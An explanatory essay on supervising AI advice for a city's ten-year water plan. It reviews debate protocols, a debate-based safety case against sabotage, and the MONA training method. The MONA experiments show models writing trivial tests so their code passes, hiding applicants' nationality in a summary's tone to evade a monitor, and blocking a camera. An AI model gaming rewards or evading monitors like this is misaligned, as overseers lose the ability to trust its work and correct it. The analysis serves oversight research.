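The 2026 version also corrects a mistake in the earlier definition of stability, which had made the main theorem wrong. The corrected theorem gives two guarantees for a debate with *d* levels of splitting. The first is for an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument. It earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. The second covers every prover, honest or not. Some estimator can hold its average earnings to

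(share of questions it answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a small error that the estimator can reduce by using more computing power.

Only the first guarantee needs stability, because a true conclusion with an unstable argument may lose, but instability doesn't help a false one win. That is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability for usefulness and not for safety. For the city, though, rejecting a plan is safe only if doing nothing is safe. If plant A is about to break down, failing to confirm a good plan for replacing it could also leave the city short of water.

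A plan that rests on one fragile estimate, such as the river staying high enough for ten years, passes the stability condition with ρ = 1, because an error in a single yes-or-no claim changes the verdict exactly as often as it occurs. The plan fails the other condition of the first guarantee, that the prover can answer every subclaim, because no prover knows what the river will do. If the planner replaces the estimate with a vote among 99 studies and only 50 are favourable, the prover may be able to answer every subclaim, but ρ rises to 50. Stability describes how a verdict depends on its subclaims, so a low ρ doesn't mean that the plan would survive a drought.

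### From theorem to training

The second guarantee is that a good estimator exists, but training may not produce it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. Nobody could do this in practice, because each correction requires knowing the truth. But the construction shows that the estimator need not be much larger than the prover, as long as each split has only a few parts. The limit on its size includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for a split into *q* subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims but more than a billion for ten, so a single vote among 90 studies is infeasible.

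Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play both prover and estimator on reading questions with known answers. They updated the estimator every training round and the prover every fifth round, because the theory assumes that the estimator can adapt to the prover's strategy. The debates didn't reliably produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed little information.

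Guan and Hou argue that the failure wasn't only due to scale, but their experiment can't establish that. Both debaters started from a model with only about a billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models, and the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities instead of using the theorem's exact rewards. The result is a reason to test the method before relying on it, but only weak evidence about how larger models would behave.

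### Choosing a subclaim at random

Li and colleagues present a simpler procedure for the same kinds of argument. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and commits to an answer for each. The critic then calculates ρ, the sensitivity of the verdict to those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that affect the verdict more, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person checks the leaf claim at the end.

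The critic doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If the proposer wrongly says that 60 of 90 studies are sound and favourable, at least 15 of the 60 must be unsound or unfavourable, so a random choice among them finds a false claim at least a quarter of the time. With *d* levels,

P(catching a false conclusion) ≥ 1/ρ^*d*

If ρ = 4 and there are three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion. Running the debate about 290 times, with one human judgment each time, would catch it with 99% probability. If every split has 90 subclaims, the whole tree has 729,000 leaf claims.

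The earlier guarantee holds on average over many questions, and its estimator may need a different strategy for each prover. The new guarantee holds for every individual question, which matters to a council with only one plan to judge. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training easier.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on any such procedure. Suppose a method learns about the leaf claims only by asking for human judgments, and must reach the right verdict at least 99% of the time. If every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the method needs at least 0.98 × ρ^*d* judgments. That minimum is 63 for the three-level example and 98 for an argument that needs all of 100 separate steps. Better debate rules can't lower it, so an overseer faced with such an argument has to check nearly every step or ask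 the planner for a more robust argument. They say that avoiding the limit would require treating human judgment as something other than a black box.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues ask what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They sketch a safety case for an AI system that does AI research inside the company that built it. The danger they focus on is sabotage, such as faked results. Developers train the system through debate and then run it in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours. They check the paper it produces and reset the data centre before the next run. The case rests on four claims:

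| Claim | What would support it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can | Evidence that they aren't avoiding strategies that would earn high rewards | Nobody knows how to get this evidence reliably |
| Debaters that play this well give wrong answers only rarely | A proof about the debate rules, and good human judges | Judges may share biases, and arguments may be unstable |
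| Errors stay rare once the system is in use | Continued training, using debates about its current work | Retraining may come too late if one error can do great harm |
| Rare errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome | A setting in which serious harm takes many bad actions | The claim fails if one bad action is enough |

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques don't make this a strong case. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, so their sketch wouldn't cover whether better pipes are worth a higher risk of rationing.

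### When one error is enough

To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. They then estimate how many bad actions sabotage would take and argue that the system won't make that many errors in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.5%, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions. The system will make five errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of making 20 or more in one run is less than one in a million.

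The errors of a system that wanted to cause harm wouldn't be independent of each other. It could make 20 in one run and none in the next three, which is still an average of five. From the average alone, the developer can conclude only that sabotage is possible in at most a quarter of runs, so they also need evidence that errors don't cluster.

A plan that the city carries out once and can't undo is a harder case. A single piece of bad advice could lead the city to demolish plant A. A low error rate across all questions provides little reassurance, because a system that is wrong 1% of the time could be wrong about every irreversible plan if such plans make up less than 1% of its work. Retraining can't reverse the demolition, though it might improve the system's next proposal.

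Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if the largest loss one decision can cause, multiplied by the number of decisions before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake. A single decision to demolish plant A could put most of that value at risk. Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail in high-stakes settings.

Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate to possible actions before the system takes any of them. A council could do something similar by rejecting any plan that doesn't survive several debates. Three debates would miss only 0.1% of bad plans if each independently missed 10%, but a flaw that nobody could locate in the first debate will probably be just as hard to locate in the third. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when the consequences are severe. That seems less likely for a long-horizon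 plan, because the severity may not be obvious until years later.

The council can also mothball plant A for one dry season and decide about demolition later. A bad decision would then do less harm, and the council could reverse it. But the council would have to make several decisions instead of one, and judge each before knowing what it will lead to.

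## Approving each step before its results are known

If the council decides about plant A in stages, its AI adviser can use early recommendations to influence how people judge later ones.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a training method meant to remove the incentive to do this. An overseer scores each step by how useful it looks for the future, and training adjusts the system to raise only the current step's score. The method is a form of process-based supervision, because the overseer doesn't wait to see what the step leads to.

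### Hacks that take one step and hacks that take several

In single-step reward hacking, a system gets a high reward for one undesired action. For example, a chatbot might agree with a user's mistaken belief because users rate agreement highly. In multi-step reward hacking, a system follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two of its steps to earn a high total reward.

Suppose the city asks its AI to write a test for whether residents are short of water, then to draw up a pumping schedule, which the city will score using that test. The AI's test measures only the average supply across the city, so the schedule passes even though it leaves one district without water. An overseer who examined only the test would find it crude but accurate, and one who examined only the score would conclude that the schedule had worked.

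Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it. But Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be harder to notice, because early steps can weaken the checks on later ones and a long sequence of actions can lead to situations no overseer has seen before.

### The two training rules

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose the action *a*ᵢ that maximises

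*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[γ*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊₁) + γ²*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂, *a*ᵢ₊₂) + …]

where *s*ᵢ is the situation at step *i*, *r* is the reward, and E is the average over everything that might happen afterwards. The sum runs to the last step. The number γ, between 0 and 1, can give later rewards less weight. Under MONA, the system learns to maximise only

*r*ᴵ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards have dropped out of the formula, so any foresight that training adds has to come from the overseer.

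Some made-up scores for the water test show the difference. In this example γ is 1, and the overseer slightly prefers the strict test because it covers every district.

| Test the AI writes | Score for the test | Expected score for the schedule | What ordinary training maximises | What MONA maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: counts a shortage in any district | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Lax: looks only at the city's average | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

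Ordinary training favours the lax test, while MONA favours the strict one. For this, the overseer only had to think the strict test slightly more useful, without suspecting a trick. If the overseer had preferred the lax test for its simplicity, MONA would have trained the AI to write that one, which would be a single-step error.

Approval can come from human ratings, a handwritten rule or another AI system. Much slower sources, such as a research project or a prediction market (where people bet on what will happen), can also work because developers can collect approvals before the system is in use. The AI may explain its reasons before the overseer gives a score, though this also gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer. The approval must not depend on the observed result of the action.

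Farquhar and colleagues support this with a theorem about incentives. An ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, reward and approval. It may still try to mislead the overseer about the current step, but it gains nothing by arranging to mislead them later. The theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a system could pick up a bad habit before this training began, or take a step that scores well on its own and happens to make a later hack possible.

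How much MONA helps with a long-horizon plan depends on what counts as a step. In MONA, a step ends when the system receives a reward or a response that it could react to. A ten-year plan delivered as one document is therefore a single step, however many stages it describes. MONA would not prevent a trick inside that document, such as using stage two to hide a fault in stage five, because it would be a single-step hack. To benefit from the method, developers would have to train the planner to propose one stage at a time and score each stage separately. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making a step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately.

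### Three experiments

Developers train a process reward model to rate each step of a solution, such as a line in a mathematical argument. Uesato and colleagues proposed this kind of step-level supervision in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. But if a developer trains a system on the sum of the step scores, the system learns to take steps that look good and also lead to high scores later, so the incentive for multi-step hacking remains. In their main comparisons, Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave ordinary training and MONA the same scores and changed only whether a later score could affect the training of an earlier step.

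In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's score depended on the share of the model's own tests it passed, and this score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. The researchers also had better tests that the model never saw.

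Under ordinary training, the model's scores rose while its code did badly on the hidden tests. One problem asked for a program that sorts a list of numbers. After about 500 rounds of training, the model was writing the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. A small penalty for long code probably encouraged this trick, since returning the list takes fewer characters than sorting it. The MONA model got lower scores in training but did better on the hidden tests, and its program sorted the list.

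Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers artificially lowered its starting performance by telling it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. They think the instruction subtly changed what the model tried.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers had rigged the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and it matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. Each decision scored 1 point if it was "correct" and −1 if it was not, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

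The model given ordinary training scored above this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For two applicants with the same income, expenses and job, it made the Welsh applicant's finances sound fine but said the English applicant's called for "careful consideration". When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's score dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 whether or not the nationalities were swapped.

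This result is the most relevant to an overseer who reads summaries, because each summary was accurate enough to pass when checked alone. But it doesn't show that the monitor caused the model to hide anything. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, rewarding references to nationality, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone instead of stating it. They think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

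The third experiment used a simulated agent on a grid of 16 squares. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the game when it detected a box going in, but an agent that first pushed a box in front of the camera could score twice. An agent that looked only one step ahead, guided by approval, never learned to block the camera. Agents that looked further ahead blocked it more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but even with large errors they could find a setting where it did the task without blocking the camera. MONA also stopped an agent from blocking the camera when it had started out doing so every time.

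The approval in this experiment came from an agent already known to behave perfectly, but a city has no such agent to consult about its water.

Farquhar and colleagues also built a series of auctions in which two AI bidders could have colluded by taking turns to win for a penny. Under ordinary training, the bidders tried several ways of signalling to each other but went back to bidding against each other, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect their training set-up was the cause, but the result is still a reason not to assume that every long sequence of rewards will produce a multi-step hack.

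### When approval comes from a simulation

An overseer who can't wait for the real result might simulate it. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried this by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and using the decision's score as the approval. The hacking came back even though the model was still trained to look only one step ahead. It learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the copy towards the decision that matched the applicant's nationality. Training no longer rewarded the model for cooperating with its own future self, but the simulated approval rewarded it for influencing the copy's decision.

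There are many ways to set approval, and they differ in how much information about results gets in. Here they run roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer sets approval | What this could mean for the water plan | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | An engineer approves only steps that fit a plan she could carry out | She turns down good steps she wouldn't know how to use |
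| Predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on | She rates the step without seeing what the AI does next | She misses benefits she can't see, and may overrate a weak step |
| Relies on a better predictor | The city opens a prediction market on the step | Traders spot a trick and bet that it will work |
| Completes the task in a simulator | She chooses the remaining steps in a computer model of the river | The AI nudges her into completing a trick without noticing |
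| Lets the AI complete the task in a simulator | The AI manages ten simulated years | The AI exploits whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Uses the real result | The city waits ten years | The incentives are those of ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it for their main experiments with language models. The simulator options will probably appeal most to someone planning a decade ahead, since a simulation is the closest they can get to a result. But training on a simulated score rewards whatever raises that score. The council could more safely run the river model on a finished proposal, as long as nobody uses its output to train the planner.

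### A follow-up with learned approval

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reexamined the camera experiment using data released by the original researchers. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never blocked the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm that the published data match the published claims, but they aren't an independent replication because they don't come from new training runs.

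Heath then replaced the perfect approval with something closer to what a real overseer might have. He trained two simple models, one to predict whether an action belonged to an intended sequence and the other to predict whether it belonged to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of games.

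An agent that hardly ever gets a box into the hole has little chance to cheat, so we can't conclude much from the fact that it didn't. Training was also very short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce an agent that does the task, or one that blocks the camera again. Heath takes the result as a sign that the hard part is now building approval good enough to teach the task.

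This kind of approval is also difficult to use for plans because training the second model requires correctly labeled examples of hacks. These are easy to get when the hack is a box in front of a camera, but MONA's main attraction was that it could work when the overseer didn't know what a hack would look like.

### Moves that nobody can foresee

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its move 37 in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring each move in advance would have given it a low score. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have made such a move difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn.

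AlphaGo could safely learn moves that no one understood because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. The city has no such rule for its water plan. If the AI proposes a step that no hydrologist understands, it may have found something they missed, or the step may exploit a fault in how the city measures success. MONA gives up the first kind of step to avoid the second. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much the city could gain from the first kind and lose from the second. A city that already has enough water, and could do itself lasting harm by demolishing a plant, would probably accept the trade.

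How much MONA restricts the AI also depends on how much the overseer can learn. The overseer may approve a step that first looked pointless once the AI has explained it or a debate has brought out the evidence for it. Amplification and debate could therefore make MONA less restrictive, though Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining it with such methods mainly to catch single-step hacks. Even with these methods, an AI trained with MONA would not learn to take steps whose merit cannot be shown to anyone in advance.

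They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking, and should try better monitoring first. They would make an exception where even a low rate of hidden failures is unacceptable and nobody fully trusts the monitor. A decision that the city can't reverse seems to fit that description.

### Byrnes and Karnofsky on hidden thinking

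The idea behind MONA is older than the name. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included a version of process-based supervision among the available safety strategies. In his version, the AI repeatedly thinks about what to do next and then does it. Most steps go ahead uninterrupted. At random moments, people stop the AI before it acts, have it generate a few alternative steps, and rate them without carrying any out. Only these ratings train the AI, and each affects only the thinking behind the rated step.

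Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued with Karnofsky about this at length and set out his conclusions in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). He first objected to the name. Suppose an AI that is designing a cheaper laser sensor for cars prints "Step 1 is to list the different technical approaches". Each printed step is the outcome of thinking that nobody has seen, which might have gone on for five hours. Byrnes called the label "almost a shell game" because it leads people to mistake the printed steps for the process that produced them.

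*All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies* contains Karnofsky's side of the argument. He wrote that the benefit was pretty much just that training never specifically rewards dangerous behaviour, and he didn't claim that people would see the AI's thinking. The AI would still have "plenty of scope to do dastardly stuff", but it would not have learned from experience that such behaviour is rewarded. At worst, people would be rewarding it for making steps look better than they are.

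Byrnes replied with a case in which training would reward a crime. An AI with internet access breaks into a website, reads a textbook it should have paid for, and uses what it learned to propose an excellent first step. The auditors see only the proposal and rate it highly. Karnofsky answered that developers could restrict what the AI may do while it generates the options that people compare, for instance by denying it a browser. Byrnes came to think it essential that the AI be cut off from the outside world during the thinking that training rewards. He agreed that, with this restriction, the method solves the narrow problem it addresses, in which a system does something slightly harmful, scores well for it and gradually does more.

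They still disagreed about how much of the danger this removes. Byrnes pointed out that hours of private thinking would still train an AI to plan, invent strategies and predict its auditors. The auditors' opinion of a step depends partly on what they expect it to lead to, so an AI that cares about the future may score better than one that doesn't. In training, the auditors would mostly approve of steps that served the AI's aims, and the scores would strengthen those aims. In a new situation, its aims could favor steps the auditors would reject, and a capable system might take those steps before anyone could correct it. Karnofsky accepted that this could happen, but thought it noticeably less likely than trouble from training that rewards unintended results.

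The MONA experiments show what happens to a hack when training stops rewarding it, but they don't test whether a capable system forms long-term aims anyway.

Random audits are also better suited to training a system than to controlling what it does. Auditing 5% of steps may be enough to teach an AI what people approve of, but the other 95% go ahead unexamined. So a council considering demolition should examine that step every time.

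### Whether the auditor knows enough

Byrnes felt more strongly about the loss of ability. He called it "potentially infinite", meaning that a system trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. He compared it to an employee who believes that the world will end just before each email goes out, and that the boss will then judge them on that email alone. Even a lazy employee normally has to deal with what happens after sending an email, but the AI has no reason to consider whether the email will get a useful answer, except that the boss might consider it.

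Judging a proposed step is hard for an auditor who hasn't been doing the work. Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper the steel in its bolts. That might be exactly the right question, but an auditor could tell only by knowing the design in detail. If only one of a thousand sensible-looking questions would move the project forward, the auditor has to prefer it to the other 999, because the AI has no other reason to choose it. Byrnes concluded that a good audit could take nearly as much work as redoing the project up to that point.

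He expected this kind of approval to work worst for steps that gather information. In his example, the AI asks to spend $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure what the rules say. The purchase is worthwhile only if the AI really is unsure, which the auditor can't check by looking inside it. The auditor can reward requests that seem useful, but can't identify those that would actually clear up the AI's confusion. This would be a serious problem for long-horizon plans, because the best early steps are often tests and measurements.

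In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky allowed that training on outcomes seems more powerful but added that this "isn't assured". The best formal answer to Byrnes is a theorem by Farquhar and colleagues. Suppose the approval for each step equals the result an expert could expect by taking over from there. A MONA system then does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose the expert's action or a better one. With perfect approval, it does as well as any system could.

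The theorem assumes that the overseer knows how good every situation is, which Byrnes denies. His auditor can't judge the question about the bolts because she doesn't know the state of the design. The experiments with language models don't show whether he is right either, since each task had only two steps and there was almost no context for an auditor to miss.

Byrnes assumed that future AI would learn mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a person does during their life, and warned that his argument might not apply to language models. He also worried that his complaints had good answers he hadn't found. The water plan looks like one of the easier cases. Much of what the AI knows about it comes from logs, contracts and drawings that an auditor can also read, and an engineer who has followed the project from the start would have little to catch up on. But if the AI bases its advice on an impression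 built up over thousands of earlier steps, the engineer is in the same position as the boss.

### Automated judges and long sequences

Software is an obvious choice for audits that expensive, but automated judges have so far had trouble with long sequences of actions. When an AI agent uses tools to carry out a task, both specialised reward models and general language models often fail to tell a good run from a similar but flawed one, and their accuracy falls sharply as runs get longer. The hard cases include complex planning and recovering from errors, both of which an adviser on a ten-year plan would need to do well.

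This seems to favour scoring one step at a time, since a step is shorter than a run. The advantage may be small late in a project, though, because judging the fortieth step may require understanding the 39 before it. A summary of those steps would be shorter, but if the AI under review writes it, the AI can influence the judge through tone, as the loan model did.

Because labelling steps by hand is slow, developers can also train process reward models on outcomes. They have a system complete a solution many times from a given step and score the step by how often the final answer is correct. This works for mathematics problems with known answers. Farquhar and colleagues rule it out for MONA because the step's score depends on outcomes, even though it looks like a judgment of the process.

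### When results are available

When people can observe results, they have good reason to use them. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compared learning from a score for each step with learning from a single total at the end. They proved that, if the data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from the total increases the amount of data needed by at most a factor that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps.

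That can still be a lot of data. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, a task of 100 steps would need 10,000 times as many examples. More importantly for long-horizon plans, the theorem applies only when every example has an observed outcome, so it does not show how to learn from ten-year plans that have not finished. It also does not address faulty scores, because it covers only how much data a system needs to do well by the score it receives.

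An experiment with people suggests something similar. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts, for how they reasoned, for both, or for neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the rest. Those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time.

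Forecasters held accountable only for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which improved the accuracy of people who read what they wrote. Forecasters held accountable for both reasoning and accuracy were more accurate than the reasoning-only group and better at sharing knowledge than the accuracy-only group.

The forecasters learned from events that happened within months, so the study is evidence for using results that arrive in time. They also had very little power over the events they predicted, whereas an AI that writes its own tests, or whose advice the city follows, can change the result people judge it by. This influence makes outcome-based training risky in the MONA experiments. The council could still score its adviser on short-term predictions that the adviser cannot influence, such as next month's rainfall, and judge whether each proposed step makes sense before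 anyone takes it.

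## Near-term results as evidence about distant outcomes

If the adviser predicts next month's rainfall well, the council learns that the adviser is good at predicting rainfall, but learns little about whether closing plant A will look wise in ten years. A near-term result is evidence about a distant one only if there is some reason to think the two are correlated.

Sometimes the city has tried an action on a small scale and wants to know what the early effects imply about the later ones, a problem that economists and medical statisticians have studied closely. At other times it is only observing something, such as the level of the river, and wants to know how much to adjust a forecast. Forecasting researchers have recently tried to quantify that adjustment.

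### Predicting a long-run effect from short-run measures

Suppose the city picks half of its districts at random and renews their pipes. It wants to know how much this will change repair costs over ten years, but after one year it has only counts of leaks and pressure surges.

Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out a method for such cases in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). The city first finds older records from places where the ten years have already passed, and uses them to learn how ten-year costs vary with first-year leaks and surges. The surrogate index is the long-run outcome that these records predict for a given set of short-run outcomes. The city then works out the index for every district in its experiment and compares the averages. Write *S* for the short-run outcomes, *X* for facts about a district from before the work (such as the age of its pipes) and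 *Y* for its ten-year repair cost:

index(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

long-run effect = E[index | new pipes] − E[index | old pipes]

If the older records show that the cost per kilometre, in thousands of dollars, is about 10 + 15 × (leaks per kilometre) + 2 × (surges per month), the calculation could look like this:

| Districts | Leaks per km | Surges per month | Predicted ten-year cost per km |
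|---|---|---|---|
| New pipes | 1 | 5 | $35,000 |
| Old pipes | 3 | 4 | $63,000 |

The estimated saving is $28,000 per kilometre, and the city has this estimate nine years before the actual bills can be totalled. The surges got slightly worse, but the index weighs that against the leaks, so the city doesn't have to rely on a single measure.

The estimate assumes surrogacy, meaning that the new pipes affect ten-year costs only through first-year leaks and surges. Once we know a district's *S* and *X*, knowing whether it got new pipes should not improve our prediction of *Y*. If the new pipes have a lining that turns brittle in year seven, the assumption is false and the estimated saving is too high. The older records must also come from places where first-year results relate to ten-year costs in the same way. For example, leaks may cost much more to repair in clay than in sand.

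Athey and colleagues tried the method on a California job-training programme that had randomly assigned people to training or to a comparison group. They already had nine years of employment records, so they could compare the prediction with what had happened. They could have used employment in the first year and a half to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, was 35% smaller than when they used the nine years of results directly. A larger experiment would have needed about 2.4 times as many people to achieve the same gain in precision (1/0.65² ≈ 2.4). The estimate based on early employment is more precise because it leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the training.

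This result is encouraging, but the case was favourable because the short-run and long-run outcomes were both employment, and people who have a job this year tend to have one next year. A course that pushed people into the first available job and a course that taught them a trade might have had quite different effects later, even if employment was equal after 18 months.

Surrogacy is also hard to check before the long-run result arrives. Athey and colleagues bound the error that results if the assumption fails somewhat, and suggest testing it on additional outcomes. The city could, for instance, use the first-year figures to predict year-three costs, then compare the prediction with the actual costs. That would detect a lining that failed in year two but not one that failed in year seven.

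The method helps less with the main decision, because plant A can't be open in some districts and closed in others. The council could look at other cities that closed a plant, but cities don't close plants at random. Those that did may have had unusually reliable rivers, which would partly explain their good results.

### The heart drugs that improved the wrong thing

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether they did. Its researchers gave patients a drug, kept those whose extra beats it suppressed, and then randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or take a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for 1,498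 patients in 1991, after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients on the two drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo. The researchers had already stopped giving the drugs because of the extra deaths.

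An action can improve a short-run measure associated with better long-run outcomes and still make those outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, though it isn't strictly a paradox because these facts don't contradict each other. Tyler VanderWeele's *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013) describes how this can happen.

An action can improve the measure and still do harm by a route that bypasses it. This is the usual explanation of CAST, since the drugs can themselves set off dangerous heart rhythms. The measure and the outcome can also share a cause that the action doesn't change. A badly damaged heart produces extra beats and is also more likely to stop, so suppressing the beats may leave the damage as it was. That alone would make the drugs useless, and even a small direct harm would then make them harmful overall.

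Third, and less obviously, an action can improve a measure in places where it hardly matters and worsen it where it matters a lot. Suppose higher water pressure is better in every district, but each unit prevents one complaint a month in a flat district and five in a hilly one. A pumping scheme raises pressure by two units in each of eight flat districts and lowers it by three units in each of two hilly ones. Average pressure goes up by one unit, but residents are worse off overall because the scheme prevents 16 complaints a month and causes 30.

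CAST could detect the harm because its patients were at high risk and the true outcome arrived within months. A council with a ten-year plan has no such trial, so for each early sign of success, it should ask in advance how else the action could affect the final result and whether anyone is measuring that. The first year's savings from closing plant A are a plausible early measure of success, but the city would get the same savings even if the closure left it exposed to drought.

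An AI planner rewarded for raising the index could also game it, for instance by lowering the pressure at night when inspectors count leaks. The older records date from when nobody was trying to produce a low count, so the city could no longer use them to predict repair costs from a low count. The city can prevent some of this gaming by choosing its early measures after the planner has committed to a plan.

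### How far one answer can move a forecast

A near-term result can be evidence about a distant outcome even if no action caused the result. A hydrologist who sees two dry springs in a row may reasonably think a drought in year eight is more likely, although the dry springs don't cause it. Planners who use signposts rely on this kind of evidence, and it helps to know how much evidence a given signpost provides.

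The value of information of a near-term question is how much its answer is expected to change a long-run forecast, in either direction. Rises and falls have to be counted alike because they cancel out on average. Anyone who expected the answer to raise their forecast on average should have raised it already.

Take a hydrologist who puts the chance of a severe drought within ten years at 20%, and compare two questions that the council could answer by waiting:

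| | River below a set mark two springs in a row | Every upstream reservoir empty next summer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 25% | 1% |
| Drought forecast after a yes | 50% | 95% |
| Drought forecast after a no | 10% | 19.2% |
| Average size of the change | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| Share of the uncertainty removed | 17% | 2.7% |

Empty reservoirs would be more alarming news, but the hydrologist almost certainly won't get that news, and learning that the reservoirs aren't empty would barely change the forecast. The river question is about ten times as useful, by the simple average in the fourth row.

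The last row uses the measure that McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, adopted for their research. They write *U* for the distant event and *c* for a yes to the near-term question:

value = P(*c*) × D[P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)] + P(not *c*) × D[P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*)]

Here D measures how far a new probability *p* has moved from an old one *q*:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

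They divide the result by the value of learning for certain whether *U* will happen. This gives a percentage, where 0% means that the answer changes nothing and 100% means that it settles whether *U* will happen. The division matters when people start from very different forecasts, because someone who gives an event a one-in-a-million chance can rarely expect their forecast to change much.

Decision theorists usually use "value of information" more narrowly, to mean how much having the information improves a decision. Information can change a forecast without improving the decision. If the council would mothball plant A at any drought risk between 5% and 60%, the answer to the river question could move the forecast from 20% to 50% without changing the vote. An overseer should therefore check that at least one possible answer would change the decision before agreeing to wait for it.

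### Asking experts what would change their minds

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested a way of finding near-term questions whose answers would be informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI or related risks and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-term forecasts.

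Each interview lasted about an hour. Interviewees gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a certain date and would raise that probability a lot. They chose the best event and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They repeated this for later dates. The resulting chain of events and probabilities is a conditional tree. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events, which is the mistake in the reservoir column above.

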